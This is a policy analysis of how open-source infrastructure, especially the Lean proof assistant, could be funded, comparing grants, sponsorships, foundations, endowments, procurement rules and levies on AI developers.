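New issues, meaning bug reports and requests from users, rose by 249%. The study estimated 127% more closed issues and 48% fewer releases, but neither effect was statistically significant. The margins of error were wide, so the results don't rule out an effect on either. If the estimates are right, the projects may have been falling further behind even though they were closing far more issues than they otherwise would have.

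Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, acknowledges the study's limits. The four projects had different goals, so a measure that suits curl's bug fixes may not suit the work on Fortran's compiler. Projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford would make a better comparison group, but they had not agreed to let researchers use their data. Developers can also be expected to write more code when they are paid to. The study doesn't measure whether the software became more secure, or what each improvement cost.

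### What small payments do to individuals

GitHub Sponsors lets anyone pay a developer directly, without a contract. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed about 100,000 GitHub users before and after the scheme began in 2019. Developers who signed up to receive money increased their output by more than 50% compared with similar users who did not. Those who received money then started fewer new projects and did less community work, but made as many commits as before. For a time GitHub matched up to $5,000 in donations to each developer, and ending the match had no detectable effect.

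Conti and colleagues suggest that payment weakened the developers' own enthusiasm. That would worry a funder of new ideas, but a funder of upkeep may be happy for a maintainer to start fewer projects and look after the existing one. The first result is also less impressive than it looks, because developers who already planned to do more open-source work had the most reason to sign up.

Other research on sponsorship is just as mixed. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that commits rose only briefly after a developer's first sponsorship. Medappa and Tunc, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found that sponsorship encourages maintenance, which people find less rewarding, but that sponsored developers share less knowledge through questions and answers. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes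 that donations don't consistently lead to more development.

These results are consistent with those for OpenSSL and the German fund if the terms of payment matter. A salary or contract gives a known person time to do agreed work, which a few dollars a month from strangers does not. None of the studies tracked whether paid maintainers stayed longer than unpaid ones, so the evidence on retention still comes from surveys.

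### Membership foundations

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, supported the early development of the programming language Rust. In August 2020 it cut about 250 jobs, including those of several people who worked on Rust. Six months later Mozilla, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft founded the Rust Foundation and committed to a million-dollar budget for two years. The companies and Rust's developers each got half the seats on its board, and a decision needs a majority of both groups.

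This rule limits what a company can force on the project, but donors can still choose what to pay for. In 2024 Google, which has an enormous amount of old C++ code, gave the foundation $1 million to make Rust work better with C++. Alpha-Omega paid for security work, and Amazon's Mark Ryland credits it with helping the foundation introduce a safer way to publish packages. Here too the evidence comes from the foundation and its donors. Nobody seems to have compared Rust's upkeep with that of a similar language that has no foundation.

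The Linux Foundation is far larger and hosts hundreds of projects, but only about 2% or 3% of its spending goes to the Linux kernel. Companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat pay most of the kernel's developers to work on it. A membership foundation may therefore employ few maintainers and mainly help the companies that employ the rest to cooperate.

### The grant that Python turned down

The Python Software Foundation looks after the Python language and its package registry, PyPI. In January 2025 it applied to the US National Science Foundation for $1.5 million over two years to build tools to check new packages for malware as people uploaded them. Reviewers recommended the project for funding, but the terms required the foundation to confirm that it did not and would not run programmes that "advance or promote" diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination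 law.

The condition covered all of the foundation's work, not just PyPI, and the government could have demanded back money already spent. Such a demand could have ruined the foundation, which has a budget of about $5 million a year and a mission that includes supporting a diverse community. Its board therefore voted unanimously to withdraw, and announced the decision in October 2025.

The grant would have been worth about 15% of the foundation's budget in each of the two years. In January 2026 Anthropic promised the same sum over the same period, mainly for the security of Python and PyPI. Anthropic's money came without the political condition, but PyPI now takes money from a lab that relies heavily on Python. PyPI had already received help from Germany's fund and from Alpha-Omega. A project with several kinds of funder can afford to refuse one of them, whereas a small proof checker that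 lived on a single grant might have had to accept the condition.

### Grants with an end date

Most philanthropic grants last a year or two. A focused research organisation gives a team more time. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission supported by Alex Gerko and three foundations.

By its own account, Lean FRO has had good results so far. De Moura says it had produced 25 releases and merged more than 7,000 changes by December 2025. In 2025 the memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 gigabytes to 3. De Moura's figures for six releases imply that they cut the computing needed to build Mathlib by about a fifth. More than a third of that saving came from a single change by Jovan Gerbscheid, a contributor from outside Lean FRO, so the grant does not account for all of it.

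In its first plan, Lean FRO chose to measure progress by active users, university courses, packages, build time, and the length of a formal proof compared with an ordinary one. These are sensible measures for a young programming language, but none would have revealed a soundness bug. A time limit makes such measures more tempting, because an organisation that must find new donors by a certain date needs to show them growth.

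### The payers compared

| Payer | Typical size | Length | Willingness to pay for upkeep | Control over priorities | Independence from those being assessed | What happens when the payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | $1 million to $5 million | One-off, or about two years | Fairly high for security, low for reviewing | Medium, through the purposes they choose | Low | Cash and access to models may end together |
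| Other companies that use the software | $100,000 a year to several million, plus staff | Up to three years for gifts, longer for staff | High for the parts they use | High | Medium | Experts may leave with the money |
| Governments | €50,000 to about £60 million | Six months to several years | High in Germany's fund, low in research programmes | Medium, through contracts and conditions | High | Work stops when the contract or the political support ends |
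| Foundations | $100,000 to $5 million, more for evaluators | One to five years | Mixed | Medium, through earmarking | Usually high | The date is known, but the next payer is not |

The sizes come from cases with published amounts. For labs, these are the March 2026 gift, Anthropic's support for Python, and OpenAI's $5 million pledge to mathematicians. Amounts from other companies range from the Core Infrastructure Initiative's $100,000 a year to Amazon's gift to Lean FRO, which must total more than $5 million. The largest government sum is the budget of Britain's Safeguarded AI, a research programme with many recipients. A single maintenance contract is usually far smaller. The foundations row includes rich individuals such as Gerko. Evaluators such as Epoch AI have received much larger grants than any proof assistant.

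How long funding lasts depends partly on its form. A company may announce a three-year gift and then employ the same developer for twenty years. A public research institute can also employ developers long-term, as Inria has with Rocq, but government funding for software developed elsewhere usually lasts two years or less.

Companies are willing to maintain software they use because they bear the cost when it breaks. Labs have shown a similar interest in security, where a neglected flaw can embarrass them, but have paid little for routine reviewing. Germany's fund exists to pay for maintenance, whereas research agencies have to show new results. Foundations differ in what they fund. Gerko's gift to the Mathlib Initiative pays for reviewing, while most of the AI for Math grants pay for new tools.

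A user company has the most control because it can pay for features and also lend staff who make daily decisions about the code. Labs could do the same but mostly fund separate projects. The German agency agrees on a list of tasks with the maintainers, who usually know best what needs doing. The American condition on the Python grant controlled the recipient's other activities rather than the software.

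Independence matters when the payer's own claims depend on the software. The "low" rating for AI labs is a bigger problem for evaluation harnesses than for kernels, because outsiders can recheck a proof more easily than they can repeat a test. Other companies get "medium" because several of the largest, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. Governments are independent of the labs, though they may want their own country's AI companies to do well. A foundation may have a donor with shares in a lab, as Epoch AI's main funder does.

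When Mozilla left, it took away salaries and experience at the same time, which shows what can happen when a company that uses the software leaves. A lab's departure would do less damage to a project that had only received cash, but it could still hurt one that relied on free access to the lab's models to repair its proofs. Government contracts and foundation grants end on known dates, so a project can prepare if somebody has time to look for money.

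### Dues that rise with use

Membership dues could provide steadier funding. For Lean, they would cover the higher estimate of Lean FRO's yearly cost, $6.7 million, if eight large companies each paid $400,000 a year, 15 medium-sized ones each paid $150,000 and 25 small ones each paid $50,000. No company would supply more than 6% of the total.

Charging by use could make assurance worse, however, because a fee for each proof check would give companies a reason to check less. Companies run these checks on their own machines, which costs the foundation nothing. The foundation could instead base dues on a company's size or its sales of verified products. Usage fees make more sense for a service that is expensive to run. OpenSSF and others argued in the open letter *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* that growing demand may force package registries to change how they operate. Lean FRO also has a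 registry, Reservoir, and a company that downloads from it thousands of times a day could fairly pay more than a student.

Membership would still be voluntary, so some companies would use the software without paying. Offering faster support or a vote on the board would persuade a few of them to join. But 48 paying members is a lot for one proof assistant, given that OpenSSF, which covers open source in general, has 117.

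### An endowment for a team of 20

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can live on the returns. Assume a team of 20 people who each cost $333,000 a year, including overheads, and a fund that pays out 4% of its value each year:

```
20 × $333,000          = $6.66 million a year
$6.66 million ÷ 0.04   ≈ $167 million
```

At $200,000 a person, the team would need $100 million. Both figures are based on investments earning 7% a year after fees and costs growing by 3%, which would let the fund pay out the 4% difference forever. If the investments earned only 6%, the more expensive team would need $222 million.

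A $167 million endowment to fund $6.66 million of work a year is a lot to ask of a donor, particularly when AI may soon make the work cheaper or a better proof assistant may replace Lean. A fund that spends everything over 20 years would need about $90 million on the same assumptions. Its rules could name proof checking as its purpose, so that the trustees could move the money to Lean's successor. A smaller fund could cover only the work that users can't do without. It would need about $42 million to pay five people to maintain the kernel, the independent checkers and their correctness proofs.

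An endowment would make maintainers more independent than any other arrangement, including from their users. A team with a guaranteed income can ignore complaints about slow reviews, so the trustees would need some power to replace that team.

### Procurement rules and a levy

Governments and large companies could also require their software suppliers to help fund proof checkers. If a ministry bought software with machine-checked proofs for $20 million and required the supplier to contribute 0.1% of the price to the proof checker's upkeep, the contract would raise $20,000. It would take more than 330 such contracts to pay for Lean FRO, so procurement is unlikely to be a main source of income.

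Governments may be more useful for setting standards than for providing money. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to take care over the open-source components in their products and report faults to the maintainers, though it does not require them to pay those maintainers. By the end of 2025, more than 5,700 people had enrolled in OpenSSF's course on understanding the act. Critics can reasonably expect such rules to produce more paperwork than repairs, since a volunteer who receives questionnaires from a hundred manufacturers has less time for the code. A good rule would require something of suppliers that a program can test, such as rechecking every proof within 30 days after developers fix a soundness bug. This would give suppliers a commercial reason to want a well-maintained checker without giving its maintainers forms to fill in.

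A levy would make AI developers pay. If the companies covered had combined sales of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year. That would fund Lean FRO at the higher estimate and a three-person team on Inspect Evals, and leave nearly $3 million for other software.

A levy is hard to justify for proof assistants alone. The sum is small, the law could take years to pass, and seven companies gave more than that to open-source security in March without a levy. Labs might also stop giving voluntarily, as the theory of donor displacement predicts. The Python case also points to the risk that a government would attach conditions to the money once it was in control.

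The argument for a levy is much stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities. A lab has little commercial reason to pay for repairs to a test that would make its model look more dangerous, and an evaluator that depends on voluntary payments has to avoid displeasing the lab. A fixed levy removes both problems, because the lab pays the same amount whatever the tests find. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. An independent board with a budget set by formula would make it less likely that a government attaches political conditions to the funding, though the government could still change the board's rules.

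### Lean in August 2028

When Lean FRO first described its plan to become a foundation, it named the Rust and Linux Foundations as models, but neither is a close fit. The Rust Foundation's initial million-dollar budget would pay for three of Lean FRO's roughly 20 employees. Under the Linux model, companies that use Lean would employ its developers. De Moura already works for Amazon, and if other developers joined him there, Lean would depend on that company even more.

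The deadline is only 20 months after December 2026, so a levy or a new procurement rule would almost certainly come too late. Dues and an endowment are more realistic, and Lean's work divides fairly naturally between them. Companies have a reason to pay dues for faster builds or better tools for AI agents, because they can see what they gain. An endowment is a better fit for keeping con-leche's correctness proof up to date, which benefits everyone who relies on Lean but no single company very much.

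The foundation could therefore seek a $42 million endowment for the five people who maintain the kernel and checkers, about twice what Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon in 2021. Dues would have to cover the other 15 people, at about $5 million a year. If only half the dues came in, the foundation could still keep 12 people. It would have to give up most new features, but Lean would remain trustworthy.

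The foundation's income would also be steadier if its members' pledges ended in different years. If every member signed up for three years in 2028 and only half renewed, the foundation would lose half its dues at once in 2031. If a third of the pledges ended each year, it would lose only a sixth of its dues in the first year at the same renewal rate, and it would have time to find new members or shrink gradually.

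A limit on any one funder would protect Lean's independence. If no company could supply more than a quarter of the foundation's income, Amazon could give at most about $1.7 million a year at the present budget. Amazon might dislike this limit, but it has said that customers trust Lean more because a community governs it. Rust's rule that both halves of the board must agree would also help, especially if Mathlib's maintainers had seats in the developers' half.

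Lean FRO does not mention the foundation in its plan for the six months to February 2027, though it may well be talking to donors privately. It has also stopped planning a year ahead because its field is changing so quickly. That is sensible for engineers, but it makes it harder for a foundation to get the three-year commitments it needs from members. Lean FRO could ask members to pay for jobs instead of features, since Lean will still need someone to review changes to the kernel in 2030, even though nobody can say which proof tools it will need by then.
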